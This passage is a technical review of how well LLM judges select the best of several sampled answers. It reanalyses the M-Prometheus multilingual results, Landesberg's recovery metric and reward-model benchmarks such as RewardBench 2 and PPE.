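The prompts were the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, translated into French, Chinese and Hindi. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct sampled 30 candidates for each prompt at temperature 0.3. The judge scored every candidate by direct assessment, and Pombal and colleagues broke ties for first place at random. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then compared the selected answers with reference answers by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each language, Pombal and colleagues converted the resulting Elo ratings into an implied win rate over the greedy answers, then averaged the three rates.

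Both the reference and the evaluating judge differ from the usual ones for m-Arena-Hard, so the results aren't comparable with other scores on that benchmark. The table shows the results next to each judge's accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages.

| Selecting judge | M-RewardBench accuracy | French | Chinese | Hindi | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
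| M-Prometheus 7B | 77.5% | 65.6% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
| Hercule 7B | 65.1% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 81.8% | 64.4% |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 68.3% | 60.8% | 51.4% | 76.9% | 63.0% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 75.2% | 61.6% | 51.9% | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 67.3% | 57.9% | 51.6% | 78.2% | 62.5% |
| Glider 3B | 70.5% | 56.0% | 46.1% | 69.5% | 57.2% |
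| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% | 52.7% | 46.4% | 68.5% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.8% | 53.3% | 49.0% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7% | 50.9% | 48.0% | 64.0% | 54.3% |

Fine-tuning raised the average win rate at every size, by 8.8 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.5 at 7 billion and 9.8 at 14 billion. The paper suggests that the benefit of fine-tuning shrinks as models grow, but these figures don't show that. The generator judging its own answers (bottom row) did about as well as the larger untuned models.

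Hercule's Chinese result is probably a little too high. Hercule has a separate model for each language it covers. For languages without one, such as Chinese, Pombal and colleagues ran all the Hercule models and kept the best result. They did this to make Hercule a stronger competitor, but keeping the best of several noisy results tends to overstate performance.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

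The paper gives no margins of error, so we estimate them here. If the selected answers beat the reference on 30% of prompts in each language and all results are independent, two judges' averages must differ by about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the selected answers win only 10% of the time, the difference must be about 5.4 points. Two judges will sometimes pick the same candidate, which makes their results more similar and lowers these thresholds. Using the same 500 questions in all three languages probably raises them.

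The 2-point lead of M-Prometheus 7B over the 14B model could therefore easily be due to chance, and the 14B model was ahead in Hindi. The top six judges are within 4 points of each other, so the test can't reliably rank them. The gap of about 9 points between the fine-tuned M-Prometheus models and their untuned versions is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Why Hindi gained so much and Chinese so little

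Much of the apparent success of selection in this experiment comes from Hindi. Without it, the three untuned Qwen judges average between 49.4% and 51.2%, which is no improvement, and M-Prometheus 7B drops to 60.4%.

Better judging in Hindi is an unlikely explanation. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had judges score the same good and scrambled texts in 122 languages. The gap between the two scores tended to be narrower in languages with less text online. Prometheus 2 8x7B, for example, gave one good text a 5 in English and a 1 in Malayalam, where it wrongly reported that the passage didn't match the question.

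A more plausible explanation is that the Hindi candidates varied more in quality. A model with 3 billion parameters probably makes more serious errors in Hindi, such as repeating itself or drifting into another language, and even a mediocre judge can reject those answers. Sampling alone may also have helped if the greedy Hindi answers often got stuck in repetition.

The conversion from Elo may also exaggerate the gain. A win rate of 78.2% means that selection multiplied the odds of beating the reference by 3.6. If the greedy Hindi answers beat the 72-billion-parameter reference model on only 2% of prompts, a rise to about 7% would be enough to produce that figure. The result would then depend on about 24 extra wins in 500. The paper doesn't report the greedy answers' win rate against the reference, so readers can't check whether this happened.

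In Chinese, four of the ten judges had win rates below 50%, possibly only because of noise. If the greedy answers beat the reference 20% of the time, Glider's 46.1% is only about one standard error below 50%. The four results also aren't independent, because all the judges' selections are measured against the same greedy answers. If those answers did slightly too well by luck, every Chinese win rate in the table is too low.

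Alternatively, a random Chinese candidate may be slightly worse than the greedy answer, and the weaker judges didn't make up the difference. Qwen2.5 comes from a Chinese company and presumably writes Chinese well, so the candidates may also have been too similar for selection to help much. A judge could also make the results worse by choosing answers that the evaluating judge rates poorly. A random-selection control would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

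The evaluating judge also contributes to differences between languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five models, including Llama-3.3-70B, on parallel material in 25 languages. It found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 between their verdicts in different languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same improvement might therefore produce different win rates in French and Hindi.

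Comparing two judges used for selection avoids part of the problem, because the greedy baseline cancels out. The next table shows how many Elo points each M-Prometheus model gained over its untuned version.

| Size | French | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 70 | 24 | 109 |
| 7B | 93 | 62 | 87 |
| 14B | 36 | 28 | 179 |

The fine-tuned judge won all nine comparisons, including those in Chinese. At 7 billion parameters, its advantage was fairly even across languages: its selections had implied win rates of 63%, 59% and 62% over the untuned judge's. Hindi still stands out at the other two sizes.

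### Accuracy did not predict the gains

Across the ten judges, M-RewardBench accuracy and average win rate have a correlation of −0.09, calculated from the paper's results. Qwen2.5-14B was the most accurate but had the second-lowest win rate, while Hercule was the least accurate and had the second-highest. GPT-4o was more accurate than all ten, at 85.8%, but the paper gives no selection result for it.

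Among the paper's other benchmarks, the correlation with the win rate is −0.11 for the English RewardBench, 0.12 for MM-Eval and 0.66 for LitEval. MM-Eval, by Son and colleagues, covers 18 languages and includes problems specific to multilingual text. LitEval measures how well a judge's scores for translated book excerpts match a human ranking.

Ten judges are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the 95% interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.68 to 0.57. The ten also combine fine-tuned judges with untuned Qwen models, which are accurate for their size but select poorly. Pombal and colleagues trained eight more judges for their experiments on training data. Across all fifteen fine-tuned judges, the correlation between M-RewardBench accuracy and win rate is about 0.40, although even that could be chance. Accuracy may therefore help in choosing among fine-tuned judges, but it clearly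 did not predict that untuned models would be worse at selection.

The contrast is sharpest in Chinese. On MM-Eval's Chinese chat questions, where the right answer is the one people ranked higher, untuned Qwen2.5-7B was right 85% of the time and M-Prometheus 7B only 59%. Yet the Chinese answers that Qwen2.5-7B selected had a win rate of 46.4%, while those M-Prometheus selected had a win rate of 55.3%. The chat set is small, with 444 pairs over seven languages, but the difference in accuracy is too large to be noise. Either people and Llama-3.3-70B judge answers by different criteria, or choosing between two answers takes a different skill from scoring thirty.

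The reward benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, while the selection test and LitEval use separate scores for each answer. This shared format might explain why LitEval had the highest correlation with the win rate. But among the eight additional judges, that correlation is only about 0.06, and the judge with the best LitEval result had the lowest win rate.

Son and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison with the same generator, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It wrote 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems, and five reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters selected among them. Accuracy on MM-Eval predicted the results well, with an R² of 0.848, while accuracy on RewardBench and M-RewardBench predicted almost nothing. Oddly, MM-Eval was a poor predictor for Pombal and colleagues. The discrepancy may arise because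 Son and colleagues tested only five models, or because mathematics answers are right or wrong while Arena-Hard answers vary by degree. Another important difference is that their selectors were reward models, which give continuous scores and almost never tie.

### Ties as a possible explanation

Suppose a judge can rank answers perfectly but gives a 5 to every candidate except the worst tenth. With 30 candidates, the experimenter then picks at random from the top 90%. The pick is at the 55th percentile on average, so it beats a random candidate 55% of the time, which is about the average win rate of the untuned Qwen models. The same judge could do very well on a benchmark that makes it choose the better answer in each pair.

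Something like this may have happened, because candidates sampled at temperature 0.3 are often similar and general-purpose models score generously. In Landesberg's experiment with Chatbot Arena prompts, coarse scores tied in 67% of pairwise comparisons. The M-Prometheus training data, by contrast, has an answer for every score from 1 to 5, which should teach a judge to use the whole scale.

An experiment on training also shows that finer scores can be more useful than more accurate ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge's scores as the reward. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings led to fewer ties in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings agreed with stronger models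 less often than true-or-false verdicts did, but the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

The results for Prometheus 2 7B suggest the opposite. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, it gave tied scores more often than a general-purpose Llama model, yet here it beat untuned Qwen2.5-7B by almost 7 points. But a judge can tie often and still pick a clear winner if it gives many 3s and few 5s.

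Pombal and colleagues don't report how often the judges tied, so this remains a hypothesis. It would be easy to test, since they released their models and code. One judge's 45,000 scores would show how many candidates shared the top score for each prompt. Averaging over the score probabilities could then break the ties. If untuned Qwen2.5-14B caught up with M-Prometheus 14B, the difference between them was mostly due to scoring habits. If it stayed near 55%, fine-tuning must have improved how well the judge tells these answers apart.

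### Does multilingual training data matter most?

Pombal and colleagues conclude that natively multilingual training data, which a model writes directly in each language, is crucial for judges that improve multilingual output. They base this on the eight additional judges. Four were trained only on the English Prometheus 2 data, each from a different base model. The other four all started from Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on the English data plus additional data.

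| Base model and training data | French | Chinese | Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English only | 56.4% | 48.7% | 80.3% | 61.8% |
| EuroLLM 9B, English only | 59.9% | 51.0% | 78.5% | 63.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, English only | 52.9% | 49.0% | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English only | 64.1% | 57.2% | 80.2% | 67.2% (61.4% in the paper) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plus scored translations | 57.9% | 49.3% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
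| Qwen2.5-7B, plus translated data in 3 languages | 63.6% | 55.2% | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plus native data in 3 languages | 66.1% | 57.7% | 82.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plus native data in 5 languages | 64.9% | 58.3% | 75.1% | 66.1% |

The paper's figures for the judge in the fourth row, Qwen2.5-7B trained on English data, are inconsistent. The main table of these experiments gives 61.36%, but the three language results in the appendix average 67.16%. The two sets of figures agree for the other seventeen judges in the paper.

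The average is more likely to be wrong than the language results, because an error in a single language would make that language's correct result an outlier. The correct figure would have to be 17.4 points lower, which would put French at 46.7% or Chinese at 39.7%, both lower than any other judge's result in that language, or Hindi at 62.8%, lower than any other fine-tuned judge's. Pombal and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025 and changed the abstract's recommendation from "natively" multilingual data to "synthetic" multilingual data.

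The correction greatly affects the conclusion. Starting from 61.4%, native data in three languages adds 7.3 points and translated data adds 5.1. Starting from 67.2%, native data adds only 1.5 points, well within the noise, and translated data subtracts 0.7. The judge trained on five languages and M-Prometheus 7B both do slightly worse than the judge trained only on English.

English fine-tuning would then account for a gain of 11.3 points over untuned Qwen2.5-7B. In this test, training a model to score answers seems to matter far more than the language of the training examples.

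The Hindi results support this reading even without the disputed figure. The judge with the highest Hindi win rate, 82.3%, had French, Portuguese and Chinese added to its training, but no Hindi. When Pombal and colleagues added Greek and Hindi, the Hindi win rate fell to 75.1%. Mistral 7B, trained only on English judgements, reached 80.3%.

Native data may still be somewhat better than translated data, since it did 1.6 to 2.5 points better in all three languages. But the averages differ by only 2.2 points, and Hercule, which was trained on translated data, came second in the main comparison. Pombal and colleagues suspect that translated data looked good to Hercule's developers because they also tested on translated material. The prompts in m-Arena-Hard are translations too, so this test may have the same bias.

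The correction also changes what the experiment implies about base models. The paper treats the choice of base model as the main influence on every measure except the selection test, but with the appendix figures, Qwen2.5 leads the next-best base model by 4 points on that test too. Its advantage appears only after fine-tuning, since the untuned model was a poor selector.

The result for scored translations is harder to explain. If the appendix is right, adding them to the English data lowered the score by 7.5 points, more than noise alone would easily produce. M-Prometheus 7B also trained on scored translations, along with native data in five languages, and shows no such loss. Perhaps the other data made up for it, or perhaps results vary more between training runs than a single run can show.

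### What within-prompt correlation would produce 66.4%?

The normal model can convert a win rate into an estimate of the within-prompt correlation ρ. At n = 30, a win rate of 66.4% corresponds to

$$\rho \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.664)\,\sqrt{2-\rho^2(1-v_{30})}}{m_{30}} = \frac{0.42 \times 1.39}{2.04} \approx 0.29$$

The estimates for the untuned Qwen models are between 0.07 and 0.10. For M-Prometheus 7B, they are 0.27 in French, 0.09 in Chinese and 0.51 in Hindi. If the judge is about equally skilled in each language, most of this variation must come from the candidates, the baseline or the conversion from Elo.

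The estimate of 0.29 assumes that a random candidate is exactly as good as the greedy answer. If random candidates had an implied win rate of 55% over greedy answers, selection would account for only 83 of the 118 Elo points, and ρ would fall to about 0.20. At 45%, ρ would rise to about 0.37. The higher estimate is nearly twice the lower, and without a random-selection control we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

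"Quality" in this calculation also means whatever Llama-3.3-70B rewards. The result is close to the 0.27 that Landesberg measured for GPT-5, but he used different prompts, candidates and standards of quality, so the similarity doesn't establish that a 7-billion-parameter judge is as good as GPT-5.

### Why Prometheus 2 7B helped here and did harm in JETTS

With Prometheus 2 7B as the selecting judge, the implied win rate over greedy answers was 62.5%. In JETTS, using the same judge produced worse output on average than greedy decoding.

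Temperature explains part of the difference. JETTS sampled its candidates at temperature 1, where the judge beat random selection but not by enough to recover the quality that sampling had lost. At temperature 0.3, there should be much less to recover. Choosing from 30 candidates rather than the ten in JETTS also allows about a third more gain.

These two differences probably aren't enough. In JETTS, Prometheus 2 7B obtained about 7% of the possible gain over random selection, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.07 in the normal model. With that correlation, even the judge's pick from 30 candidates would beat a random candidate only about 54% of the time. A win rate of 62.5% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22.

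The judge therefore seems to have done better on these candidates, or to have been held to an easier standard. The answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model responding in three languages, and its errors may have been easier to spot than those of the larger generators in JETTS. Six of the eight JETTS datasets also cover mathematics and programming, where an answer has to be correct. Llama-3.3-70B can reward an answer for being clear or complete, as GPT-4 Turbo could on the AlpacaEval part of JETTS, where selection did help.

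### How later work has used the judges and the test

Developers of newer multilingual judges have compared them with M-Prometheus mainly on accuracy. *mR3* does so, as does *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026), which deals with judges' preference for text that reads like a translation. Accuracy predicted the gains poorly in this experiment, so these comparisons don't show whether the newer judges would also select better answers.

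*Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) describes a similar test on m-Arena-Hard with a more useful baseline, a single sampled answer instead of a greedy one. Six Qwen, Llama and Aya models with 8 to 72 billion parameters generated answers by sampling at temperature 0.8, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the selected answers with the baseline. Sampling alone can't produce a gain over that baseline, although using a single sample adds some noise.

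Future experiments could also report scores in a way that allows comparison between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that judges that are highly accurate at comparing pairs of responses can still give systematically higher scores in some languages than in others. In the languages where it scores higher, such a judge would probably give more candidates the top score on a five-point scale, and so produce more ties.

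## Why accurate judges can be poor selectors

A judge can agree well with people on average and still be bad at choosing among several answers to the same prompt. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on about 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. Two of the judges ranked the systems almost exactly as the voters did, with only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. On single pairs of answers, however, the five judges agreed with the voters only weakly, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.217.

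A judge's mistakes on single pairs largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts. But best-of-n selection makes one choice per prompt, and a good choice on one prompt doesn't help a user who gets the wrong answer on another.

### Prompt averages and deviations

A judge's score for candidate i on prompt x has two parts, the average score for that prompt and the candidate's deviation from it. True quality splits in the same way:

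$$S_{x,i} = \bar{S}_x + s_{x,i}, \qquad Q_{x,i} = \bar{Q}_x + q_{x,i}$$

All the candidates for a prompt share the same $\bar{S}_x$, so the deviations alone determine which one scores highest. A judge could get every prompt average wrong and still select the best candidate every time. The usual check on a judge is its global correlation with reference scores, which pools all prompts and candidates and so depends on both the prompt averages and the deviations. The within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations.

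Landesberg gives an example with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Suppose they answer the pancake question, and the judge gives each of them 8 out of 10. Picking at random then gives an average of 0.74, while the best answer is worth 0.90. Suppose there is also a second prompt, on an obscure point of tax law, where each of the four answers is worth 0.50 less and the judge gives them all a 3. Over the eight answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with quality, but they don't help the experimenter pick the best answer to either prompt.

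Recovery measures selection directly. It is the share of the possible gain over random selection that the judge obtains:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{perfect}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example it is zero. Unlike the normalised helpfulness in JETTS, recovery leaves out the effect of sampling.

### GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidates each. Llama-3.3-70B generated three candidates, one of them with a different system prompt, and Llama-405B generated the fourth. GPT-5 scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an earlier data release.

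| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tied pairs | 67% |
| Best candidate chosen (25% by chance) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%) |

A correlation of 0.47 would pass many informal checks, yet GPT-5 obtained only about a fifth of the possible gain. The reason is that most of the variation lies between prompts: 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Global correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts, and these shares fix the weights:

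$$r_{\text{global}} = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}} \approx 0.77\, r_{\text{between}} + 0.22\, r_{\text{within}}$$

The within-prompt part contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. If GPT-5 had ordered the candidates at random, its global correlation would still have been about 0.41. If its deviations had matched the reference perfectly, the correlation would have risen only to about 0.63. Landesberg also proves that any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of recovery.

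GPT-5's scores reflected quality differences between candidates but greatly understated them. When one candidate was 10 points better than another by the reference, GPT-5 scored it only about 1.8 points higher on average. Candidates almost always tied for the top score, so in practice GPT-5 eliminated some candidates and the choice among the rest was left to chance.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which Landesberg treats as a major cause of its poor selection. But in his simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while cutting it to five lowered recovery to 40.8%. Twenty levels would therefore have been nearly enough if GPT-5 had spread each prompt's candidates across them instead of bunching them together.

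### Five judges compared

Landesberg then ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 of these prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

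In the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation ρ. All five results are within 6 percentage points of that prediction, despite the ties. Global correlation is 11 to 23 points higher than recovery for every judge.

Global correlation nevertheless ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. It overstates how useful a judge is, but may still show which of two judges is better on a fixed set of prompts and candidates. It is misleading when the candidates change or when someone reads it as an estimate of the gain.

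GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-5, a surprisingly large difference between two closely related models. Landesberg used the reference scores as given and calls them proxies for true quality. If a language model with standards similar to GPT-5.2's assigned them, GPT-5.2's results would partly measure that similarity.

He suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation (ρ) of about 0.4, where recovery is near 50%. In his conversion table, a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and reached only 21%. The simpler rule that recovery roughly equals ρ fits his data better at the low end.

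### How easy candidates inflate the results

Each prompt also had a fifth answer from Llama-3.3-70B, which was instructed to be unhelpful. Landesberg left this answer out of the main analysis, then added it back to test its effect.

| Measure | Four ordinary candidates | With the bad answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on pairs without a tie | 67.6% | 88.2% |
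| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

GPT-5 was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. It correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that contained a bad answer, and those pairs raised every average.

Recovery rose too, so an easy set of candidates can also inflate it. If an answer worth 0.10 is added to the earlier four, worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that rejects it and ties the rest still averages 0.74. Random selection now averages only 0.61, so recovery rises from 0% to 45% even though the user gets no better an answer than before. A recovery figure therefore applies only to candidates like those in the test. A test for quality-aware decoding should use several samples from the generator the experimenter plans to use, at the same temperature.

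### One generator, several samples

The main experiment didn't meet that condition, because its candidates came from two models and two system prompts. Landesberg also ran a small pilot that met it. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The global correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%.

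Twenty-four prompts are far too few to justify alarm at this result. If prompts varied as much as in the main experiment, the interval of about 2 points either side for 5,000 prompts would grow to roughly 32 points either side for 24. The true recovery could then be anywhere from well below zero to above 30%, a range that includes the 29% the normal model predicts.

Landesberg also provides better evidence from 512 mathematics problems in an existing collection, where one model had written all the candidates for each problem and every answer was marked right or wrong. The within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. The global correlation was 0.38, much closer to the within-prompt figure, because differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. So recovery also seems to be close to ρ when one generator writes all the samples, at least when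 answers are either right or wrong.

### Attempts to get more out of the judge

Recalibration can't do much to improve selection. It replaces each score with a better estimate of quality, but usually through a function that preserves the order of the scores, so the top candidate stays the same. Across the five judges, such a recalibration raised global correlation by an average of 23% and changed recovery by −0.3 points. This result doesn't count against Kargi and Salinas's calibration of Elo ratings, because they already had the ratings in roughly the right order and wanted their sizes to be accurate.

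Adding answer length to the recalibration can change the order of the answers. It raised recovery by 2.6 points but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. Length probably carried a little information about quality. If it put 60% of the formerly tied pairs in the right order, selection would improve even as average agreement on untied pairs fell. Landesberg says that the tie-breaking improved recovery mechanically and did not follow quality. That can't be quite right, because his baseline already broke ties at random, and an uninformative tie-break would do no better on average.

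Averaging five scores per candidate reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Asking the judge to think step by step before scoring made it slightly less accurate.

Asking the judge for a range around each score proved more useful. Landesberg simulated sending a quarter of the prompts to a perfect judge. Choosing the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26% of the best possible improvement over random choice. Choosing those with the smallest gap between the top two scores captured 5%, because that gap was nearly always zero.

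Direct comparison gave the largest improvement. GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers that it had also scored individually. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21% to 61%. When the individual scores tied but the reference did not, GPT-5's comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises the overall recovery figures.

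In a stricter test with four candidates and all six comparisons, pairwise judging did worse than single scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, single scores | Recovery, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round robin also used more than twice as many tokens. But the samples are again small. By the same scaling as before, each recovery figure has a margin of error of about 16 points for 100 prompts and 25 for 40. The margins on the differences should be somewhat narrower because both methods judged the same candidates, but drops of 14 and 11 points could still be chance. GPT-5's single scores also recovered 79.8% here but 21% in the main experiment. Chance alone can't explain that difference, so something other than the sample size must have changed. JETTS, which used many more prompts, found that comparisons usually beat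 single ratings. The safest conclusion is that a large gain in best-of-2 doesn't guarantee one in best-of-4.

### Benchmarks built around selection

Some newer benchmarks come closer than RewardBench to the actual task of selection.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the source of Landesberg's mathematics problems. PPE contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and a separate set of 2,555 prompts on mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and exact instructions. Each prompt in the second set has 32 answers from a single model, which a program or answer key marks as correct or incorrect. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because selection makes little difference there.

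The benchmark measures how often a reward model's top choice is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. It also tests judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The best judge, Athene-RM-70B, was right on 69% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The real-world results behind PPE's often-cited 77% correlation come from trained models, not best-of-n selection. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and Arena users voted on the trained models' answers. The reward models' accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena results best. The best-of-n measures predicted them less well, perhaps because the training method prevents the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes during training.

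*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. The format alone could explain much of the drop, since the right answer now has to beat three others.

Some of the wrong answers are easier to spot than others. For some prompts, Malik and colleagues asked models to make subtle factual errors or to answer a slightly altered question, and reward models caught these requested errors more easily than natural ones. Landesberg's results are consistent with this. Recovery was 87% on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts and 32% on the PPE mathematics problems, again with four candidates.

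### Does RewardBench 2 predict best-of-n gains?

Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak generator, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each reward model then picked one answer to each prompt. Across the reward models, the average result of the picked answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

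The generator was deliberately weak, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. That choice is sensible for testing a benchmark, but it means that the 0.87 applies to conditions that favour a clear result.

The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results can also depend on the range of reward models compared. Malik and colleagues list best-of-16 results and scores on several benchmarks for 17 of their own reward models. Three of these are deliberately bad, having been trained on data with flipped preference labels. The table gives correlations calculated from these figures, with and without those three models.

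| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correct answers | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |

RewardBench scores predict best-of-n selection much less well among the 14 working reward models than among all 17. With the three broken models included, every benchmark looks excellent, and RewardBench even beats its successor, but any test can separate working models from broken ones. Two of the working models, trained only on the Skywork preference data, scored 87% and 88% on RewardBench but selected worse answers than most models that scored around 78%. Skywork's developers assembled that data from existing sets to do well on existing benchmarks.

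Fourteen models are too few to show which benchmark is best. The 95% interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.18 to 0.88, and many of the models are close variants of one another. The correct-answer part of PPE also shares two test sets, MATH and IFEval, with the best-of-16 evaluation. The human votes have no such overlap, but they predicted the results at least as well.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers that differ subtly in content or in style. It reported that better scores on these pairs correlated with larger best-of-n gains over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, using a 13-billion-parameter generator.

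None of this carries over to training. Of the reward models Malik and colleagues list, the one with the highest best-of-16 result produced one of the worst models when they used it for reinforcement learning, probably because it was built on a different base model from the one being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but that a less accurate one can do better in reinforcement learning.

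### When accuracy predicts gains

That proof shows that accuracy must have some relevance to selection. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to how well it selects when the benchmark's wrong answers resemble the candidates it will have to reject, and a poor guide when they are much easier to spot or fail in other ways.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a clear example of the second problem, with judges of text about images. Two judges had nearly the same benchmark accuracy (59.7% and 60.3%), but one was much better at detecting descriptions of things that weren't in the image, and the other was better at reasoning. Across eight combinations of task and candidates, benchmark accuracy didn't predict the gain from best-of-n in either direction.

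To predict best-of-n results, a benchmark for judges must also define quality the way the task does. The mathematics part of RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n results in mathematics and programming especially well. Results on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow exact instructions, were harder to predict. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers that are both accurate and helpful, but only one meets a particular user's wishes. The best judge they tested was right on at most 76% of pairs in any subject area. They report that their benchmark predicts best-of-n results for individual users better than earlier benchmarks do.

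Testing more answers per prompt also helps. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that scores based on five answers per prompt tracked the results of using a reward model more closely than scores based on two. For the same total number of answers, adding answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. Several 2026 benchmarks follow this approach. *RMGAP* (2026) counts a judge as right only if it ranks the preferred answer above three others, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) has the judge rank a whole set of answers to the same instruction. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, checks its rankings against best-of-16 results, but it measures those results by similarity to a reference text, which is a weak measure of good counselling.

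The judge should also give its answers in the same form on the leaderboard and in selection. Malik and colleagues tested language-model judges both by having them rate each answer separately and by having them choose among all four, and reported whichever worked better. They found that the ratings often tied. A judge could therefore score well on the leaderboard by comparing answers, then do badly when an experimenter uses its ratings to select. Reward models rarely give tied scores, which may be one reason the correlation across the 113 reward models was so high.

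The M-Prometheus experiment met few of these conditions. The judges were all working models of similar accuracy, they selected by whole-number ratings, and the candidates came from one generator at a low temperature. One would therefore expect a weak link between benchmark accuracy and gains.

An experimenter can measure recovery on the real task instead of relying on benchmarks, and this takes relatively few labels. With reference scores for about 500 of his 5,000 prompts, or about 2,000 labelled answers, Landesberg estimated GPT-5's recovery at 23%, with an interval from 17% to 29%. That sample is enough to distinguish GPT-5 from a judge with 48% recovery, such as Claude Sonnet 4, but it would not be enough to rank Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4.1-mini, which has 44% recovery.

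## When the selecting and evaluating judges share errors

Using one model to select answers and another to evaluate them doesn't help much if both make the same mistakes. The measured win rate can then rise even when the answers are no better, or are worse.

### How a gain can appear without better answers

Suppose both judges like a confident tone, which has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. The selecting judge then picks confident answers more often, and the evaluating judge gives them higher marks for it. Write Q for a candidate's quality, B for the bonus that both judges give it for the irrelevant feature, and E and F for each judge's own noise. The selecting judge's score S and the evaluating judge's score V are

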